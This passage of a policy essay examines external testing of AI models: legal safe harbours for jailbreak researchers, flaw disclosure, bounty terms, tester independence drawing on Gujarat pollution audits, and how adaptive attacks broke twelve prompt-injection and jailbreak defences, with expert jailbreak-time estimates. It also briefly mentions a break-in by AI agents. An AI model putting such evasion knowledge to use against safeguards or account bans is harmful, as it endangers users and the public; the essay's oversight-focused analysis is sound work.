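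In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A student who got a chatbot to give instructions for self-harm could report the prompt, wait 90 days and publish. If an automated system banned her in the meantime, she could get her account back, but she would have no protection if she sold the prompt instead of reporting it.

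The most important condition is that the company can't be the sole judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. The proposal doesn't cover criminal liability, which companies can't waive. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, so the paper recommends that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours.

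More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, though the scope remained unclear. Other developers made slow progress, and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

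The California report endorsed a safe harbour like the one for cybersecurity testers. It also recommended more openness about invited tests, including how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose. The report offered these as principles for legislators and took no position on any bill.

### Whom to tell

Software researchers have an established routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that his process for AI flaws was far more ad hoc, and that he often didn't know whom to tell. A flaw in a model can affect every company that builds a product on that model.

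The California report adds that a jailbreak for one developer's model often works on others. It calls for a system that would route each report to everyone who may need to act. For now, researchers have to do this themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) argues for a robust system of third-party flaw disclosure for general-purpose AI. At the Stanford workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face had presented one design, coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes automated checks of reported flaws, a scope that expands as people find new uses for a system, and a process for settling disputes.

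Disputes are likely because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic, which was judging a complaint about its own product, replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

A different bypass, found by Amazon researchers, led the US government to restrict the model for two weeks that month. The Decoder reports that many less capable models could spot the same software flaws that Fable 5 found after the bypass. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale could prevent some overreactions, but it would be more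 credible if someone other than the developer assigned the scores.

### What companies and legislators have adopted

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt for their programmes on its platform. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations it follows. A company that adopts the safe harbour promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party does. HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone what good faith means or withdraw protection retroactively, which meets the main condition of the 2024 proposal. But adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can display its badge and still exclude jailbreaks.

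Legislators have done less. The disclose.io review covers ten state measures on frontier AI, including the laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, and finds no safe harbour for security researchers in any of them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has none either. Connecticut's law comes closest, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes a test that the system's owner has approved. California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, but it doesn't protect researchers while they look for flaws that might cause one.

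### Bounties and their terms

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but the company sets the rules. The main public programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) offers rewards for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. It leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns.

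Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026 cover infrastructure and code, and give an email address for jailbreaks. The terms still give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. Researchers must wait for the company's written confirmation before telling anyone that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic later opened a separate HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

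The OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July, is one of the private programmes. Its terms are closer to those of an invited test:

- **Selection and payment.** Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses among them. A universal jailbreak earns $50,000, and partial successes may earn less at OpenAI's discretion.
- **Access.** Applicants need an existing ChatGPT account. The announcement doesn't offer a helpful-only model or a view of the model's internals.
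- **Time.** The programme is ongoing, so testers can spend months on an attack.
- **Scope.** The jailbreak must defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI has set in advance. After 27 July only GPT-5.6 was in scope, until OpenAI announced otherwise.
- **Publication.** Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The announcement has no rule on them, though applicants disclose their affiliation.

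Its predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), shows how narrow such a challenge can be. A single prompt had to make the model answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, so someone who got the same answers over twenty messages would not have met the challenge. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers and findings, so a participant couldn't have warned the public if OpenAI had left a vulnerability unfixed.

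This prize is a sensible way to buy information about one very dangerous kind of failure, and its open-ended schedule is better than the few days that many invited testers get. But the public learns little from it, because outsiders can't tell whether an unclaimed prize means the safeguards are strong unless they know how many people tried, for how long and with what success.

### Whether uninvited work counts

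None of the main pledges, codes and laws lets a developer use uninvited work to meet a duty of external testing. The 2023 White House pledge covered pre-release red-teaming in one commitment and outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities in another. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code protects people who test after release, but apparently only those the developer has accepted.

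A hobbyist with no ties to a developer, and so little reason to please it, may not qualify as an independent evaluator under the Code. The hobbyist meets the ban on dependence, but is unlikely to have the contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policy that the Code's definition also requires.

There is good reason not to let uninvited testing replace a commissioned test, since a developer can't schedule it and it may leave a particular danger unexamined. Regulators could still make use of the findings by requiring developers to disclose credible outside reports and explain what they did about them.

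### The risk of sheltering attackers

Developers reply that a researcher and a criminal can type the same words. Anthropic says that when someone asks Fable 5 to help break into a network, a security test differs from an attack only in who is asking and whether they are authorised. It therefore expects to block such requests, even from professional red-teamers, until it can limit access to people it trusts. Draft guidance from NIST describes the same difficulty. The difficulty also arises in tests of the model's own safeguards, because someone trying to extract instructions for making a virus can always claim to be checking the filter.

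Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people do, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get none. This seems convincing for the legal safe harbour. Fear of an OpenAI lawsuit over its terms of service doesn't deter criminals, and a promise not to sue people who report flaws doesn't help those who keep them secret.

The technical safe harbour is riskier, because account bans are themselves a safeguard. A company can restore a researcher's account after an appeal, but it can't take back working instructions for making a pathogen, so vetting testers is reasonable for biological weapons. Vetting is much harder to justify for bias, privacy or bad medical advice, where one more harmful answer in a test does little damage.

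Blocking everyone who looks suspicious also hurts defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits, rather than the companies, could vet researchers. Each organisation would hold traceable access keys and answer for any misuse. This would make it harder for a developer to exclude its critics, as long as it didn't also choose the organisations. Hobbyists would still need a way to get access, and disclose.io asks developers to publish what "vetted" means so that people without an institution can qualify.

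## Whether a tester chosen and paid by the developer can be independent

Researchers who test without an invitation have no obligations to the developer, but they have little more access than a customer does. The developer usually chooses the testers who get more access, and it pays many of them. The EU Code and the Illinois law each include a rule about financial ties to protect independence, but testers can depend on a developer in other ways.

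### How findings get softer

Suppose a developer hires a small firm to test whether its new model's safeguards stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. The firm gets past them in 6 of 200 attempts, all with a method that took its best tester several days to work out. It could report that a skilled attacker can defeat the safeguards, or that the safeguards held in 97 per cent of attempts. Both statements are true, but the developer would rather publish the second. The developer will also choose a tester for its next model in four months. The firm knows this, so it has a reason to favour the second statement even if nobody asks it to.

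The pressure on a tester's independence depends on four conditions: the developer picks the tester, the developer supplies money or access that the tester needs, the results leave room for judgement, and the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. A tester that refuses payment still needs access, as METR acknowledged after its work at OpenAI.

Letting developers choose their testers can lower standards even if every tester is honest. A developer that changes testers after each troublesome report will eventually settle on the firm that tests least thoroughly. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

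Companies have chosen and paid their own financial auditors for decades. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They add that a large audit firm may be able to withstand losing a client when the partner in charge can't, because the partner's career depends on the account. For the same reason, big consultancies may not be more independent AI testers than small non-profits. But Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

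### Bias without bad intent

Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors argue that most auditors who slant their conclusions don't know they are doing it. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed their own biased assessments. If AI testers are similar, a tester's sincere assurance that it felt no pressure is weak evidence that its findings are unbiased, and penalties for corruption will do little to deter people who think they are being fair.

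The 2006 paper also describes how small concessions grow. If an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, the next year it has to either accept something slightly worse or admit the earlier mistake. Similarly, an AI tester that said three days was enough to test one model would find it awkward to say three days was too short for the next.

People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a reason to prefer testers who design their own attacks over reviewers who, like the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, only check the developer's work.

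### Friends, shares and future jobs

Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies. No rule about fees would address this entanglement, which can lead both groups to overlook the same risks. For example, if a tester and a developer's head of safety studied together and both believe that biological weapons are the main danger, they may design an excellent test for that danger, but neither may think to check whether the model gives tenants bad legal advice.

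Beliefs can also bias a tester against the developer. Someone who has argued for years that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as alarming. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have views about AI but ask them not to let those views determine the finding in advance.

Shares are easier to identify but can be hard to sell. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time after receiving them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would apply their ban only to lead auditors. The stricter rule seems better where enough qualified people remain, but in a very small field it could exclude the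 only person who knows how to run a particular test.

Testers face a similar conflict of interest when they hope to work for the developer or sell it consulting services. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue. Research is divided on whether such fees biased audits, but Kalkar and colleagues would still bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

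### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their air and water pollution. The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

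Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on an experiment with 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest they changed four things:

- **Assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random.
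- **Payment.** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

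Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73 per cent of their readings were just below it. Independent measurements found that 59 per cent of the same plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

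Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28 per cent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate audit because the regulator rarely closed plants for small violations, but threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

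Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they don't know how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Some false reporting continued. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

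### What carries over to AI

The old Gujarat system limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant and let the regulator decertify them for false reports. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting while plants chose their auditors and almost nobody checked the readings. American laws and bills that rely on revoking verifiers' licences could fail in the same way.

Random assignment and flat fees could work much the same way for AI tests. Re-checks are harder to adapt. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but if a second red team breaks a safeguard that the first team couldn't, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled. A re-checker can at least confirm that the first team made the attempts it reported, and can repeat them on the same version of the model.

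A regulator could also test the testers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. In red-teaming, the regulator could have a developer add a known weakness to one test version without telling the testers, then see who finds it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose proficiency tests for evaluators, with some hidden among their routine cases. A team that missed several obvious weaknesses could not easily attribute its results to bad luck.

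The market for AI testing is also much smaller. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms shared hundreds of plants, and each visit took about a day. Only a few teams can thoroughly test a frontier model, and they need weeks to learn a developer's systems. If three teams qualify and one of them advises the developer, random assignment can only choose between the other two. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI better than drawing a new tester for every model.

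Someone must also have the power to act on accurate reports. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants could lose their electricity, but under the White House Accord, a developer faces no legal penalty for a bad report. Even a perfectly independent tester might therefore produce a better report without the developer improving the model.

### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it breaks | Main cost |
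|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Secrecy about the tie, but not the tie itself | Little money, but possible false reassurance |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job with the developer soon after the test | Fewer people willing to become testers |
| Pooled fund | Direct payment and, if the fund assigns testers, the developer's choice | A levy and a new body to manage it |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer's choice and its threat not to renew | Officials who can judge testers, and a legal right of access |
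| Rotation | Long relationships and the hope of indefinite renewal | Each new team has to learn the developer's systems |
| Right to publish | The developer's power to hide or tone down a bad report | A risk to trade secrets, and developers may share less |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and probably the weakest on its own. Moore and colleagues (2006) cite evidence that advisers may give more biased advice once their clients know about a conflict, perhaps because they feel they have given fair warning. Readers also struggle to correct for a disclosed conflict. If a tester discloses that it gets 40 per cent of its income from the developer, they can't tell how much to discount its findings. But disclosure is still necessary, because nobody can exclude a tester for a conflict they don't know about.

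Brundage and colleagues say **cooling-off periods** should apply in both directions, so that people wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. A one-year wait would make testers less tempted to please a future employer, but it would also make testing less attractive to researchers who may later want to work at a leading laboratory.

Research on financial auditing has found mixed results from rotating auditors. Moore and colleagues still recommend rotation, but with a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which the client can't dismiss the auditor. The ban on dismissal seems more important than the rotation because it removes the immediate penalty for a harsh report, as a guaranteed term does for an embedded evaluator.

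A right to publish helps even when the developer chooses the tester, because others can see a bad report and judge the tester's work. But the developer can still hire someone else next time, and public criticism may make that more likely. The right would therefore work best if the tester also had a fixed term. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence in 2026 show how much the wording of such a right can matter.

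### A common fund or an official choice

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies each put about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so even a $10 million contribution could pay for several.

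Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to start the fund. That would be quicker than waiting for a law, but a voluntary fund would shift some of the pressure from assessors to the fund's managers. They would know that a company that disliked a report could stop contributing, even though it couldn't drop the assessor.

Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory. They cite two American precedents: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors and collects legally required fees from public companies, and the Food and Drug Administration, which has charged pharmaceutical companies for reviewing their products since 1992. Under their plan, testers would submit bids with a written test plan, and an administrator would consider quality before price. A developer could object to a tester only over a documented conflict or a lack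 of qualifications. Testers would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of whether the results were favourable or how many failures they found. A reserve would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original testers could veto.

This comes closest to the Gujarat reform because it combines outside assignment, central payment and re-checks. It would be slow to set up, since most of the institutions it needs don't exist. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, which leaves little time for a round of bidding before each launch, so the administrator would probably have to assign a team to each developer for a year or more.

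A regulator could also assign testers directly. Britain's financial regulator can require a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, whom either the regulator or the firm appoints. This arrangement doesn't need a separate fund, but testers may want to please the officials who assign them. A government that wanted a favored domestic developer to launch quickly could assign a lenient team as easily as the developer could hire one.

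Moore and colleagues describe a market alternative in which companies buy insurance against losses from inaccurate accounts and the insurers hire the auditors. Because insurers pay for the mistakes, they have good reason to want accurate audits. For AI, this could work for common harms such as data leaks. It is less promising for catastrophes, because insurers have few past cases on which to base a price, and one event could cost more than they could pay.

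### The case for letting developers choose

Developers can reasonably reply that they know who is good at this work, while a regulator might assign a team that has no conflicts of interest but doesn't know how to run the test. An expert with a financial tie may find a flaw that an independent beginner would miss. This argument can be right, but the people who make it often profit from it. Accounting firms once made a similar argument for doing both auditing and consulting. Enron's chairman told the American securities regulator that Andersen's double role was "valuable to the investing public", in a letter that Andersen's lead partner at Enron had drafted.

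Developers also share secrets more readily with testers they trust. As long as access is voluntary, an unfamiliar team forced on a developer could get little more than a chat window. This objection is much weaker where testers have a legal right to see what they need, just as the law gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be inside the plants.

Reputation should discipline testers too, since anyone who wants reliable evidence has little reason to hire a firm known for easy passes. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with few firms. But it clearly wasn't strong enough to discipline auditors in Gujarat, and Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant, uncertain loss of reputation can outweigh the immediate reward of keeping a client. In AI, reputation probably works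 best for tests of safeguards, because users may break a badly tested filter within days of release. It is much less effective where mistakes stay hidden, as they can with catastrophic risks.

The best argument for paid testing is that developers often want to know about their flaws. A developer that hires people to break into its network gains nothing from a flattering report, and a bounty of $50,000 for a universal jailbreak gives testers a strong reason to find one. A developer has little reason to choose a lenient tester when it uses the findings to fix its product, but much more reason when it wants to reassure customers or a regulator. The same firm, for the same fee, could therefore be an excellent source of private advice and a poor source of public assurance. Readers have good reason to believe the firm if it publishes a serious flaw in its client's model. If it finds nothing, they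 need to know who chose the firm, who could have dismissed it, and whether anyone checked its work.

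## Whether external testing can match an adaptive attacker

A tester with no ties to the developer can still miss a weakness that an attacker finds later, because the attacker can keep working after the tester's contract ends. Security researchers allow for this by judging a defence on how well it withstands an attacker who knows how it works, designs attacks specifically for it, and changes method when one fails. They assume the attacker has as much skill, time and computing power as a real opponent could plausibly bring.

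The assumption that the attacker knows the defence goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. AI developers may keep the details of their filters secret, but documents leak, staff change jobs, and an attacker can learn a lot by seeing which requests a filter blocks.

Testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks can't match an adaptive attacker. If a developer trains a filter on 500 known jailbreaks and then tests it on the same 500, the filter will probably do very well, but a real attacker who finds all 500 blocked will write a new one.

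### Twelve defences that looked strong

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard to 12 recent defences. Most aim to stop prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document hijacks an AI agent, and the rest aim to stop jailbreaks. The defences' designers had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested with fixed sets of old attacks or with generic automated attacks that had small computing budgets.

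Nasr and colleagues instead used attack programs that improved each attempt based on the defended system's response to the previous one. These programs succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against two of the defences, the success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to over 95 per cent with adaptive ones. The most resistant filter still failed 71 per cent of the time.

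Knowledge and persistence both helped the attacker. Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. Against Data Sentinel, another defence, the attack program did badly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly improved on them. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that Data Sentinel was strong.

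The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended systems for $20,000 in prizes. Together, they beat every challenge, including a selected subset of scenarios on which the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Most individual attempts failed, though. On one model, only 0.4 per cent of submissions got past MELON. At that rate, a lone tester who made 20 attempts would have had about a 92 per cent chance of failing every time, and might have reported that MELON worked.

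These results don't apply directly to commercial chatbots. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time on research benchmarks, while large developers combine trained refusals with several filters and ban suspicious users. The researchers also gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether an attacker could break each defence at all. Policymakers also need to know how much effort breaking one takes, since a safeguard that a specialist can break in a month may still stop most people who would misuse a chatbot.

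### How long experts need

The most useful public figures on the effort needed to jailbreak a model come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By December 2025, UK AISI's red team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert got one model to answer questions about biological misuse after spending 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting such answers from a model released six months later took more than seven hours of expert work and a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

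Progress was uneven across types of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of UK AISI's red team, gives jailbreaking times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A test that finds no jailbreaks for biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that the same model would resist misuse for cyberattacks.

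In 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers publish some results like this in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those specific attacks.

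OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better. Before its release in September 2026, four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the company's criteria, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added mitigations. Its account of the private testing doesn't give the hours each organisation spent, so readers can't compare their effort with UK AISI's six or seven hours. OpenAI still thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

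Money is another way to measure effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but it found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These estimates are more useful than a pass or a fail because they show that two of the models would stop an attacker with $1,000 to spend, at least against the attacks FAR.AI tried. They don't show whether either model would stop an attacker with $50,000.

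### What the standard demands of a test

The table lists seven things an outside test needs to imitate an adaptive attacker, and compares them with the terms outside testers commonly get and the best terms some have had.

| Demand | Common terms | Best terms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | Little information about the safeguards | UK AISI saw prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and its monitoring models' reasoning |
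| Unthrottled queries | Ordinary customer limits, sometimes very low ones | A separate testing interface for the four teams on GPT-6 Astra, with unpublished query limits |
| No bans | Uninvited researchers can lose their accounts | OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI |
| Time | Days, such as the less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several months for UK AISI at OpenAI; the EU Code gives 20 business days as an example |
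| Skill | The developer judges who is good enough | Teams that combine experts in attacks and in biology; the EU Code expects evaluators to match likely misusers |
| Freedom to change method | The developer sets the scope, and some bounties accept only one form of jailbreak | UK AISI attacked single components as well as the whole product |
| Retesting after fixes | One test shortly before launch | UK AISI and OpenAI repeated rounds of attack and repair |

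Most of the best terms come from one arrangement, UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, which came close to the standard. Most outside tests don't come close, and Charnock and colleagues found that even the recent improvements, such as access to models' reasoning, had reached evaluators inconsistently.

Whether a flaw looks serious can depend on whether testers are free to change methods. In July 2025, CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. After more analysis, its team combined the flaws with a different type of attack, aimed at the AI model itself, and got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI's contract had covered only conventional software flaws, or had ended a few days earlier, CAISI might have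 reported that both flaws were harmless.

Retesting matters because a developer can fix the exact attack a tester reported without stopping a close variant. A fix can also create a new weakness, or block so many legitimate requests that the developer later loosens it. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that stopping one set of jailbreaks doesn't always make the next set much harder to find.

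Testers need skill, which is also a reason not to rotate them too often. OpenAI says that working with the same private teams over several launches lets those teams learn its safeguards and refine their attacks.

### What a short test can find

A simple calculation shows how much time matters. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and an expert would need 40 hours on average to find it. Suppose also that the search time is exponentially distributed, so the chance of finding the jailbreak in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the expert has already searched. The chance of finding it within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−t/40).

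A 10-hour test finds this jailbreak 22 per cent of the time, while a 160-hour test (20 working days for one person) finds it 98 per cent of the time.

Suppose a reader of the test report starts out thinking that a model is as likely to have a jailbreak as not. Out of 200 such models, 100 would have one. A 10-hour test finds about 22 of these jailbreaks and misses 78, so 178 models get clean results and 78 of them, or 44 per cent, have a jailbreak. The clean result has barely changed the odds. A 160-hour test misses only about 2 jailbreaks, so about 2 of the 102 models with clean results, or 2 per cent, have one.

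The answer depends heavily on how hard the jailbreak is to find:

| Average time to find the jailbreak | Chance that a 10-hour test finds it | Chance that a 160-hour test finds it | Chance that it exists after a clean 160-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 76% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 98% | 2% |
| 400 hours | 2% | 33% | 40% |

UK AISI's experts needed close to seven hours to get past the better-defended model's safeguards in 2025, though that was a single result. If safeguards of that strength were still typical, a short test would often be enough. But as safeguards improve, a developer that keeps giving testers one week will get more clean results partly because a week is no longer long enough to find the weaknesses. Those results would exaggerate how much the safeguards had improved.

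### Where the calculation goes wrong

Starting from even odds that a jailbreak exists is probably too generous to the developer. UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025, and OpenAI expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model. If the 40-hour average is right, a reader who starts out 90 per cent sure that a jailbreak exists should still be 88 per cent sure after a 10-hour test finds nothing, and 14 per cent sure after a 160-hour test finds nothing. A reader who starts out 99 per cent sure should still be 64 per cent sure after the longer test.

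Testers also learn as they go, so their chance of success changes over time. A team might spend its first 20 hours learning how the filters behave, with no real chance of breaking them, and then need another 20 hours on average to succeed. The average is still 40 hours, but a 10-hour test would find nothing, so a clean result from it would not be evidence that the filters are secure. If testers instead try their most promising ideas first and then run out, they will find more in the early hours than the formula predicts and less in the later ones.

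Every hour counts the same in the formula. Four people who work 40 hours each supply 160 hours, but if all four learned their methods at the same company, they may spend much of that time repeating one another's failed attacks. A fifth person with an unusual background might find the jailbreak in an afternoon. This is a good reason to hire two small teams that work separately, even though one large team would be easier to manage.

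The largest gap is between the testers and the whole public. After release, 1,000 hobbyists might each spend an hour trying to break a popular model. If each of their hours is a tenth as productive as an expert's, their combined effort equals 100 expert hours, and they would have a 92 per cent chance of finding the 40-hour jailbreak. They don't need to coordinate, and only one has to succeed and post the method.

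Outsiders can also find jailbreaks quickly. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 through extensive internal and external red-teaming. But the US government restricted the model over a cyber jailbreak three days after its release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

### Real attackers face limits too

Developers can fairly object that the standard describes an attacker who doesn't exist. OpenAI gave UK AISI conditions that no criminal would have. By the end of their work in 2025, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI says that in normal use, those alarms would probably have led to a ban before the attacker finished.

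Bans make an attack harder, but how much harder depends on details that a test with bans switched off can't measure. An attacker who sets off 300 alarms while developing a jailbreak, and loses an account after every 20, would need 15 accounts. That may be enough to stop most people if each account requires a verified identity, but it is a minor nuisance if each requires only an email address. OpenAI plans for attackers who split their work across accounts or take over the accounts of trusted users.

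Bans also protect much less once someone shares a method. Developing a jailbreak sets off hundreds of alarms, but someone who copies it may succeed on the first try. In Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, a technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. Bans don't protect models with downloadable weights at all, since the developer can't see how people use them. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

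The best answer to this objection is to run two tests. In the first, testers work without bans or limits to find out whether the filters themselves can be bypassed. In the second, they start with ordinary accounts and a realistic budget, and record how many accounts they lose before they succeed. A developer that runs only the second test may mistake a good ban system for a good filter, and be unprepared when a way past the filter spreads.

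### Whether better access makes up for less time

Invited testers sometimes know more than an attacker would, which can make each hour of testing more productive. The four teams that tested GPT-6 Astra, unlike ordinary customers, could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

If such feedback made a tester four times as fast, a 10-hour test would be worth 40 ordinary hours. It would find the 40-hour jailbreak 63 per cent of the time instead of 22 per cent. If the chance that the jailbreak exists was 50 per cent before the test, a clean result would lower it to 27 per cent instead of 44. This is a big improvement, and it burdens the developer much less than delaying a launch by a month. The 10-hour test would still leave far more doubt than 160 hours with the same access.

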